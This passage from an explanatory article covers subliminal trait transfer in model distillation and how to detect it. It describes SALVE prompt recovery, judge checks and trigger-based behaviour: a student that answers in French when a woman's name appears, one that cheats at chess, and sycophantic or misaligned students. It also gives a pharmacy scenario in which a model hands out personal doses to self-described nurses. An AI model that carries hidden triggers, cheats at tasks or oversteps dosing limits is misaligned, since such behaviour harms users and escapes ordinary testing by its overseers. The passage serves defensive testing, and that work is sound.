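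The test can't detect a bias that both judges share. If both favor the chain's brand, the 5.5 points include the effect of that shared preference along with every other effect of training. A comparison with the starting model shows that something changed, but measuring how much of the shared change came from the judges would require human labels or a judge known to be neutral.

Kim and Choi suggest a check that takes less compute and can be run before training. The developer gives the judge a trait and then its opposite, and tests whether the difference in scores favours answers that would move the student towards the trait. In the tests with undesirable traits, the three designs with the weakest match showed no transfer. The check requires access to the student's weights and a list of traits to test, so it can't find traits that aren't on the list.

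### Testing the data and the student

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches data for a trait without the user having to name it first. It finds a block of numerical vectors that, when used in place of the system prompt, makes the training data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put these vectors into words and searches for the wording that best fits the data. On number lists from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. SALVE also worked on lists that hadn't changed the student's behaviour, and on the pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment.

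The recovered prompt may leave out weaker traits, since one short text can describe only the most prominent effects. It may also include invented details, such as the mention of being judgmental about carbs in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data. So far, Hu and colleagues have tested SALVE only on data in which they had deliberately planted a trait. Blocking a trait is harder still. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that keeps students from expressing a trait when only a minority of several datasets carry it, but doesn't stop them from learning it.

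The pharmacy therefore has to test the trained student too, even if the data look clean. It should test with the exact system prompt it will use with customers, because the wolf experiment shows that a trait can almost vanish under a different prompt. It should repeat the tests whenever the system prompt changes.

Direct questions can miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Students can also show a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that other preferences often grew more in students than the teacher's own preference did. If a teacher was too permissive about ibuprofen doses, the pharmacy should also test its student on paracetamol and sleeping tablets.

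Ordinary tests are least likely to find behaviour that needs a trigger. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on the teacher's number lists and on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

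If the pharmacy's student model gave personal doses to 23.5% of users who said they were nurses, and nurses sent 1% of the test prompts, 500 prompts would produce about one such reply. A reviewer would probably dismiss it as a stray error. The pharmacy is more likely to catch this behavior if it writes pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as the user's job, age or language, and compares the replies. But any word could be a trigger, and the pharmacy can only vary the details it thinks of.
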